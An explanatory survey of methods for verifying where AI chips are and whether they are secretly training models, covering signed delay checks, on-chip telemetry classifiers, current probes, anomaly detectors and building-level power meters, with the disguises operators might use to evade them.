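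For export controls, IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for replies. A chip that replies too late has not been shown to be outside the forbidden area, so an operator gains nothing by slowing the replies. The limit must also allow for signals that travel by radio or satellite, at up to 300 km per millisecond. Using that speed makes the distance limit physically impossible to beat, but IAPS's experiments with real network delays suggest that chips outside the forbidden area might then fail more than half the time. More servers close to data centres would help, but someone would have to maintain and protect them.

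*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud machine. The measured delays were consistent with the machine's true site and ruled out nine of 11 decoy sites around the world. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. A verifier therefore also has to be sure where its measuring points are.

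Some methods estimate a more precise position from typical internet speeds. Their median error can be below 10 km when there are many well-placed servers, but they are easier to deceive. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers could shift the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmark servers shifted the apparent location by about 700 km.

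The checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But a chip can reply only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network, and smugglers usually divert chips before then, in transit. A registry could expose the diversion later if the chip never makes its first reply from the declared site. A reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is renting it, so chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet would pass the checks.

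### What a stolen key can do

The signature proves that the responding device holds the chip's private key. If someone extracts the key, a decoy at the declared site can answer every challenge on time while the real chip runs in another country. More landmark servers would not help, because the decoy is at the declared site. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting this key as the main security problem.

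Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design the system protecting these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a state that owns the chips has. However, each chip has its own key, so the operator of a large hidden cluster would have to extract thousands of them. How much this deters cheating depends on the cost per chip, which may fall as laboratories gain practice.

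Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that are harder to copy than a key. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. A server would record each chip's results for many random inputs before the sale, then repeat one of those inputs later and compare the results. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs.

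Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling millions apart, and the results would have to remain stable as the chips age and change temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1% would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty to the timing, or 2,900 km to the distance. Tee and Happel list consistent running time as a requirement, along with proof that an attacker cannot run the program faster or simulate the chip. For now, the fingerprint is better suited to confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than to measuring its distance.

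### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to making location checks a condition of export. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are and require companies to report suspected diversion. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last of the lawmakers whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

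The Act may not lead to delay checks on every chip. The November draft also allowed facility inspections or company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted a company's certificate only if a US-headquartered firm kept continuous, secure control of the chips. If the final rules are looser, some owners could comply by submitting the kind of paperwork that smugglers have already forged.

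The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its own software supports Foster's account. Fleet Intelligence, optional data-centre management software that Nvidia introduced in December 2025, can estimate which country a chip is in from the chip's signed identity and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

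On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the global count. According to Nvidia, the software also relies on a program that runs on the customer's server. An operator who controls the server may be able to tamper with that program or switch it off. The chip's signature is harder to fake, and a registry would make a missing report suspicious.

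### Privacy and backdoors

Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act of that name, replies that the Act forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a kill switch or other feature that hinders a chip's functions. It does not ban such features. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate, so the worry that tracking could lead to remote control has some basis.

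China has raised the same concern as a customer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Under a treaty, China would also have little reason to trust checks that depend on an American company's servers and keys. Both sides would need to inspect the software and run their own landmark servers.

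Critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would register chips and inspect their owners, have called it a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten answers that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines this way, and that people who buy phones and laptops would not need a licence. The comparison works for registration and inspection, but less well for Plan A's proposal to let either government eventually halt the chips remotely, because a medicines regulator has no such power over pills already sold.

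How much a location check intrudes on privacy depends on what else the software collects. IAPS argues that a delay check lets owners prove a chip's approximate location without revealing what it is computing. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI objects that a version of the bill went further by raising the possibility of "workload verification", which could expose what customers are computing. Fleet Intelligence already collects data on utilisation, memory traffic, power draw and temperature, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on the server so that owners can see what it sends.

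## Recognising training from readings at the chip

An accelerator at its declared address might be answering users' questions, as the operator says, or training a forbidden model. These two kinds of work load the chip differently, and three studies tested whether an outsider could tell them apart without seeing the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that the chip reports about itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor, but with a detector that learns only from permitted work.

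All three report high accuracy on undisguised workloads. They differ more in whom the verifier has to trust and in what happens when the operator tries something new.

### How training differs from inference

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, the chip applies those changes to the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

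That ratio alone does not reveal training, because an outside observer doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. An operator who trains more slowly can keep energy use down to the level of inference. Another simple test compares how much arithmetic a chip does with how much data it moves to and from memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to examine how the readings change over time.

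Gargiulo and Kulp found that a brief drop in the chip's current during the optimiser update distinguished training more clearly than anything else in their recordings. The update's speed probably depends on how fast data can move through memory, so the chip does little arithmetic and draws less current.

### Counters built into the chip

Nvidia's chips provide readings through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second: how much of the time the processor and the memory are busy, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and its server. Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the chip's work, and they contain no model weights or training data.

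Readings at the chip are crude. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines processor utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a chip that continuously does a little arithmetic counts as fully busy. Yang (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the power sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power during only 25% of the running time. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on a faster measuring tool, new power values arrive only about ten times a second. An optimiser update that lasts a twentieth of a second can therefore fall between two readings.

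Rahman and Tajdari compensate by looking at longer stretches, usually 30 seconds. They summarise each stretch in 166 numbers, such as the average power, its variability and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the stretch. In the version they propose for actual use, one forest separates AI from other work and another separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't evade it just by running the chip at a lower level.

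The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. Training accounted for 867 runs, of which 421 were disguised. The other 537 runs were inference or other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. At that false-alarm rate, a chip doing no training would produce about 88 false flags a day, so a verifier would have to combine results from many time windows before acting.

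Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on Nvidia GPU models that they had left out of its training data. When they left out one model at a time, accuracy stayed above 99% for every model. When they trained the classifier on data from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A regulator would therefore need examples from a range of chip models, though not from every model it monitors. Rahman and Tajdari did not test accelerators from other companies, such as Google and Huawei.

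### When the operator adapts

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then gave the classifier examples of them. The 20 families of disguise ranged from reducing the load on the chip to making training resemble other work. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

A verifier usually won't have examples of an opponent's latest disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier without one family of disguises at a time, then tested it on that family. Average detection was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when the tests also included disguises from an opponent who had studied its inner workings. Detection was lowest, at 42.6%, when such an opponent mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter form of training that adjusts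 only a small set of added weights.

These averages are probably too favourable to the verifier, because the classifier had still learned from other disguises invented in the same round. Testing each classifier on the next round's disguises before it had seen any of them is more realistic. On that test, detection was 20 to 95% in the second round, 48 to 57% in the third, 71 to 100% in the fourth and 6 to 100% in the fifth. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. The results fit this once the defender has had time to respond, but in the second, third and fifth rounds the operator's best new disguise initially escaped detection more than half the time.

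The forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* responds that a verifier should assume from the start that the operator knows how the detector works. It suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret and changing them regularly. This would make it harder to schedule training around the measurements but would not help against a disguise that runs all the time.

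Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect. On servers with up to eight GPUs, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it, even when their detector had not been trained on the disguise being used. The chips have to exchange data as they train, which gives the operator more to conceal. This result is encouraging because large training runs use thousands of chips, but it is based on only four families of disguise.

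### Who controls the counters

All of these results depend on the counters being genuine. It is reasonable to assume this when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer controls the software it runs but not the host machine. A treaty inspector can't make the same assumption about an operator who owns the hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log. An operator could also save the readings from an honest job and send them again during a forbidden one. A better classifier wouldn't catch this, because the readings would be genuine measurements of honest work.

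Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list three things an inspector would need: a way to read the counters that the operator cannot alter, signed readings with protection against reuse, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. All three depend on tamper-resistant hardware.

An outside meter can partly check the chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with the electricity entering a desktop computer during 49 different jobs. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer added 68 to 80 watts. Some of the disguises made the ordinary processor work much harder and raised this to between 180 and 230 watts. The chip's counters did not show the extra activity.

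Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that would remain useful even if neither the chip nor its host can be trusted. They send the chip a new puzzle and time the answer. On an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip, answers took longer when a small language model was also running, and longer still with a larger one. In another test, the verifier stores random data in the chip's memory and, at unpredictable times, asks the chip for a calculation on it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, the answer arrives late.

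These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is occupied, but not that it is training. The memory test also can't distinguish the monitored chip from another of the same model, so an operator might use a spare chip to pass it. Monfared and colleagues consider that acceptable and describe their measurements as indicators of use rather than proof.

### A sensor that the verifier owns

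Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by using a Rogowski probe, a coil that clamps around a cable and measures changes in its current through the cable's magnetic field. The probe was on the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The operator controls everything that runs on the chip but not the probe. The verifier still has to make sure nobody tampers with the probe or replaces its signal, which probably means keeping staff at the site.

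The dataset contained 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of them of undisguised work. That work covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The detector sorted these 930 recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with about 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

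The sensor could be much slower, since most of the useful information lay below 20,000 cycles a second and accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings a second. Slower readings might also better protect the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical traces of computation to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Counters that a verifier reads once a second reveal far less.

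The other 680 recordings were of training disguised as inference in four ways. The detection rates below are given as 95% intervals across the 17 models. For four of those models, Gargiulo and Kulp also measured how much slower the disguised training was than ordinary training of all the model's weights.

| Disguise | Detection with no examples of disguises | Detection with examples of the other three | Loss of training speed |
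|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

LoRA was again the hardest to detect, because its optimiser update takes up only about 1% of a recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single deep, brief dip in current, which raised detection to between 98 and 100%. They designed the rule after seeing the disguise, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar one. When they set the rule's threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another.

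Because of the losses in speed, a disguised run needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time as an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a state would accept a doubling, so the extra chip time may not deter cheating. But if an operator has a fixed number of unverified chip-hours, a disguise that triples the chip time cuts the amount of hidden training by two-thirds.

Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require installing a probe for every chip, or millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They also think this kind of classification can't settle compliance alone, because it is too coarse to distinguish permitted training from prohibited training.

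### Learning from permitted work

A classifier learns from examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a classifier would be reliable between rival states. The verifier would probably prepare the examples on its own chips, while the operator might use different chips and software, as well as disguises that the verifier had not anticipated.

Scher and Thiergart propose recording "signatures" of permitted work at the monitored site instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm what was running and record the chips' power or network activity. After that, they would check only whether new readings matched these records. To hide training, the operator would have to make it look like one of the recorded jobs, which is harder than making it look unlike training in general. Scher and Thiergart expect that a few large inference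 jobs would occupy most chips, so a small number of signatures could cover them. The inspectors would still see valuable secrets, and might have to live on site with limited contact with home.

Kimpson published a test of this idea in November 2026, using 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The declared work was inference with a small language model, including reading prompts and generating text, along with periods when the chip was idle. The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features of its rhythm and frequencies, ignoring the overall strength of the current. It then scores how unusual each window is.

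The score comes from an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits a set of examples at random points until each one stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate and so gets a higher score. Kimpson built the forest from declared work only, then scored separate recordings of declared work and set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the level that 95% of their windows stayed below. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row do not.

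On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, and Kimpson counts these as detections. For the others, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In separate recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every type of disguise, including training that ran beside inference on the same chip.

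There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only about 28 minutes, with no false alarms. A sample that short is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour of text generation, or about 150 a day. The test day included no declared prompt reading, so the false-alarm rate for prompt reading is unknown.

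### Loud and silent failure

The method depends on reference recordings. Some teach the detector what declared work looks like, and others set the threshold. Kimpson altered each set to test the effect. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during honest work, so the verifier can notice the problem. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and gives no sign of a fault.

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
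|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 188 of 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Text generation only | Flagged, but 164 of 188 episodes began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Text generation to teach the detector, idle periods added when setting the threshold | 0 of 188 episodes caught | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Most difficult disguise missed completely | Fewer windows flagged | Silent |
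| Training makes up 7% of the teaching recordings | Ordinary full training missed completely, LoRA still caught | No increase in flagged windows | Silent |

The third row could result from an honest mistake. A detector built without readings from an idle chip gives idle periods high scores. If those scores are used to set the threshold, it rises from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores for training. The last two rows represent an operator who secretly trains while inspectors are making the recordings. Inspectors therefore have to be sure what is running throughout the recordings. They also need to record on several days, because a detector given a short reference from one session flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of that session.

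A verifier can check for silent failure by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one in the third row flagged 0.17%, so a single test would expose the failure. The test is less useful when training has contaminated the recordings used to set the threshold. With the 5% contamination in the table, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed all training that used the most difficult disguise.

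A monitor that passes the test can therefore recognise the training used in it, but may still miss training that is better disguised. Kimpson recommends test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. To design these jobs, the verifier has to imagine how an operator might cheat, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something unlike the declared work, whereas an alarm from a classifier means that the work resembles training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which scored about the same as training. It also flagged a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them, so no model was trained. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent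 explanation.

Signatures are therefore best suited to an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run. Each new type of work needs another recording, and usually another look at the code. A cloud company with thousands of customers could not keep up and would probably do better with a classifier.

Kimpson also tried classifiers on the same recordings. One classifier, fitted to readings from the monitored chip that included examples of training, caught all 188 episodes too. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation.

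Classifiers that Kimpson built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings transferred less well. The version trained with examples of disguises caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The version trained without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading, but it missed one of the three runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, and Kimpson does not use the comparison to rank the two approaches. The results do support Scher and Thiergart's concern about using a classifier outside the setting it was trained in, because the verifier could not have known in advance which mistake each version would make.

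### From one chip to a cluster

None of these experiments approached the scale of a frontier training run. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3 405B, and ran on one GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp also used one GPU, and recorded inference only while the model was processing prompts. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips work in sync, but a commercial data centre also runs a much wider range of honest work than these experiments tested.

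The disguises were limited too. Only Rahman and Tajdari tested an opponent who adapted to the detector, and they used standard AI software without rewriting the low-level programs that control the chip. Kimpson's disguises were fixed in advance and did not include the mixture of LoRA and inference that was hardest to catch in the other two studies. The margin was also small, with windows in the most difficult run scoring as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. An operator who could repeatedly test changes against the detector might close that gap.

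A verifier would also need access to a very large number of chips. Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole facility, which a basic meter can record.

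## What a power meter on the building can show

A meter on a building's electricity supply combines the power draw of every chip inside into one reading. A verifier needs far fewer of these meters than probes clamped to individual chips, and the operator can't falsify their readings with software, but the single reading loses most of the detail about each chip. In October 2026 Kimpson, Baker and Graham published two papers on these meters. In one, they test whether a meter can show that a training run is under way. In the other, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, they work out how much hidden computation it can rule out. The meter is much better at detecting training than at ruling out hidden computation.

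### The rhythm of a training run

The thousands of chips in a large training run pause together, so their dips in power add up and are visible at the level of a building. If the chips paused at random moments, the dips would cancel out. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these synchronised pauses can make the power use of a single data centre swing by tens of megawatts. In the paper's recordings, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

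In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, inference made the power fluctuate more than training did. Training concentrated its fluctuations at one frequency, while inference spread them over a wide range of frequencies.

The frequency of the training line drifts, however, as the run speeds up or slows down. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours, and ordinary temperature changes shift its speed by 1 to 2% over a day. Simple tests that look for a fixed frequency work poorly when it drifts. Kimpson and colleagues tried two such tests, and the better one caught 98% of runs with a steady frequency, but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

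### Following a moving line

Their own detector builds a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each frequency over time, and looks in it for a line that may move slowly. To build the chart, it cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

It then divides each value by the median for its frame and takes the natural logarithm. On the resulting contrast map, a frequency of typical strength scores 0 and one ten times as strong scores 2.3. A general rise in fluctuation doesn't change the map because it affects the whole frame equally.

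Finally, the detector searches for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency in each frame. A path gains the contrast at every point it passes through and loses one point for each step it moves up or down in frequency:

Score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

In symbols, this is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, L is the contrast at that point and λ is the penalty for each step of 0.0625 Hz, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1.

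Suppose a training line is ten times as strong as the median and moves one step in every frame. The path that follows it gains 2.3 points and loses 1 in each frame, so it scores about 1.3. Inference also produces strong points by chance, but they are scattered across the map, so a path that jumped between them would lose more than it gained. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

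There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by moving from frame to frame and keeping only the best path to each frequency, because a worse path to the same point can never turn out better later. Researchers have also used the algorithm to track signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data.

### Detection rates and the meter required

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 simulated recordings of a site with one dominant training run and 200 in which inference replaced that run. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected every run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest wander tested, 1.5 Hz. An idealised test given the average spectrum of both kinds of site detected every run, so a better detector could add little.

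The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the threshold allowed false alarms on at most two of the 200 honest recordings, and two in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.6%. All the simulated sites, including the honest ones, also ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs that together drew a tenth of the AI power. The threshold is set so that these jobs rarely trigger an alarm, so the detector is meant to find a site's main job and would probably miss training on a hundredth of its chips.

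The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32%, because each reading then covers about one complete cycle and the high and low phases cancel out. If the meter filters out fast fluctuations before it takes a reading, as many instruments do, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

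Equipment of this quality is already common on the grid. NASPI, a North American group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, notes that operators widely use phasor measurement units to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of how data centres behave on the grid, says these instruments report 30 or 60 readings a second. Utility records that only give use over intervals of five or 15 minutes are too slow. A verifier would have little trouble buying a suitable meter, but would need to concentrate on protecting it from tampering.

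### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and tries eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in all. The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. The table gives the lowest detection rate for each kind, and for a second form of work variation that they tested afterwards.

| Disguise | Lowest detection rate per window | Measured cost |
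|---|---|---|
| Varying the work in each step, same average | 27% | 93% more compute |
| Varying the work in each step, with some very long steps | 45% | 267% more compute |
| Random pauses between steps | 76% | 159% more time |
| Making the rhythm drift | 97% | 356% more time at one setting |
| Shifting the timing of steps, moving the rhythm within the searched band, softening the changes in power, partly filling the dips, or mixing in other jobs | 100% | Mostly not measured |

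Pauses and drift are expensive because the chips stand idle. Varying the work keeps them busy, so it costs no processing speed, but the model learns less from the same data. Each training step averages the corrections suggested by a batch of examples, and larger batches bring diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard approximation:

Progress per step = B ÷ (B + Bₙ)

Here B is the batch size and Bₙ is the batch size at which a step makes half the maximum possible progress. In the test, Bₙ was about 14 units of data. An ordinary step of eight units therefore makes 36% of the maximum progress and a step of 64 units makes 82%, which is only 2.3 times the progress for eight times the data.

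In a test that trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, or pieces of text, the most effective disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and still needed 81% more after the training settings were adjusted to suit it. It is uncertain whether this applies to a frontier model, because the test model was more than ten thousand times smaller than Llama 3 405B. The formula also implies that an operator whose batches are normally well below Bₙ would need less extra compute, since returns from larger batches have hardly begun to diminish at that point.

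The tests that mixed in other jobs only covered hidden runs that used at least 20% of the site's AI power, so they don't show whether the detector would catch an operator who secretly trains on a tenth of the chips and truthfully declares what the rest are doing.

### Accumulating evidence over a day

A disguise that hides most five-minute windows can still fail over a whole day. To combine the day's results, Kimpson and colleagues turn each window into a multiplier. They compare its score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculate p, roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high. The multiplier is

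m = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that scores among the top 1% of honest windows gets a multiplier of 5, one at the top 25% gets 1, and one with the lowest possible score gets 0.5. The verifier starts at 1, multiplies by each window's multiplier in turn, and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000.

For an honest site, the multipliers average 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000 dollars, however long the game lasts. If honest windows are independent, the verifier can therefore check the product after every window and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones has a multiplier of about 35, so two such windows are enough for an alarm, which can come within ten minutes if the training is undisguised.

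Against work variation with very long steps, this test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the more effective form, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day.

Watching for longer would do little to detect the other 13%. In 25 of the 200 runs, the windows looked so much like honest ones that the evidence did not grow on average. Whether a run escaped detection depended heavily on its natural rhythm, which the simulation chose at random. The hardest runs to detect had rhythms in a range that covers about 40% of those simulated, so an operator who aimed for that range might escape about a third of the time, but would still need the extra compute.

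### Simulations and real buildings

All of these detection rates come from simulated recordings. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training load with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based that model on published measurements but could not test it against private data from large sites. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Measurements on a single chip are a poor substitute. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%, because a chip working alone does not have to wait for others. Kimpson's later current-probe recordings are real, but they also come from one chip.

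The best public evidence from a real building comes from the utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025 its engineers noticed power swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line in Virginia. The swings began just after another line had gone out of service, so they looked like grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced them to a 100 MW data centre whose load was cycling at 0.4 Hz. The utility's own instruments were enough to identify the building without its operator's help.

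The recordings by Mishra and colleagues support the idea that a computing load can produce a clear rhythm outside the building, and that the rhythm's frequency can change, as it did continuously on some days in December 2024. But the researchers don't say what the computers were doing, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the detector would have been right to flag the activity as training.

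The rhythm was also often too slow for the detector. Over about a year the most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, below the 0.3 Hz at which the search begins. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) says a training step lasts between one and ten seconds, and any step longer than about 3.3 seconds falls below the search band. Kimpson and colleagues argue that slowing the rhythm would put an operator at a disadvantage because it requires larger batches, but this would not deter an operator whose large run already has slow steps. The verifier could use longer frames to search lower frequencies, or look for the fainter lines that a slow cycle may leave at two or three times its frequency, as the 0.4 Hz cycle did at Dominion. Either method would need its detection and false-alarm rates measured again.

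### Innocent loads with a rhythm

The detector finds any load with a steady or slowly changing cycle, whether or not it comes from training. To test how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier three classifiers that were more elaborate, examining up to eight features of the recording or the shape of its waveform. They simulated five loads that were not training a model, including a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

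A better algorithm would not solve this, because no detector can distinguish two loads that draw power in the same way. One of the five loads carried out every calculation of a training step and then threw away the result. A cheating operator has no reason to run such a decoy, but an honest operator may well have equipment or jobs with a regular cycle. The A100's power management produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. Controllers on different chips don't work in step, so this line should fade relative to the training signal in a large cluster.

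Equipment can also cause oscillations well outside the searched band. Cheerla describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation at a data centre that lasted about two hours and came from its uninterruptible power supplies. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record this as a false rhythm of 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the band. Taking 20 readings a second would avoid this error, which is a good reason to exceed the minimum specification.

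Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known harmless lines and ignoring them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with their instruments. Inspectors would need access to the site to compile the list. An operator who learned what was on it could try to move a training run's rhythm onto one of the ignored frequencies.

### Batteries and power smoothing

An operator could also smooth the power draw before it reaches the meter, without changing the training run. Batteries or capacitors would supply power while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips exchange data. If they stored enough energy, the meter would record a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this. Smoothing would not slow the training, so their figure of 93% more compute does not apply to an operator who can afford the equipment.

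Grid companies also want smoother loads. Southern Company, a US utility group, limits a site's regular power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. Nvidia has built minimum power levels and limits on sudden power changes into its GB200 chips. Choukse and colleagues tested Firefly, a program that fills dips in power use by running extra calculations, and it slowed the main job by less than 5%.

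Partial smoothing may still leave a usable signal. When Kimpson and colleagues partly filled the power dips in their simulations, the detector caught every run, because it detects a line in the frequency spectrum that stands out from nearby frequencies, however small the power swing. A site that only just met Southern Company's limit would still have swings about as large as those Dominion's engineers traced.

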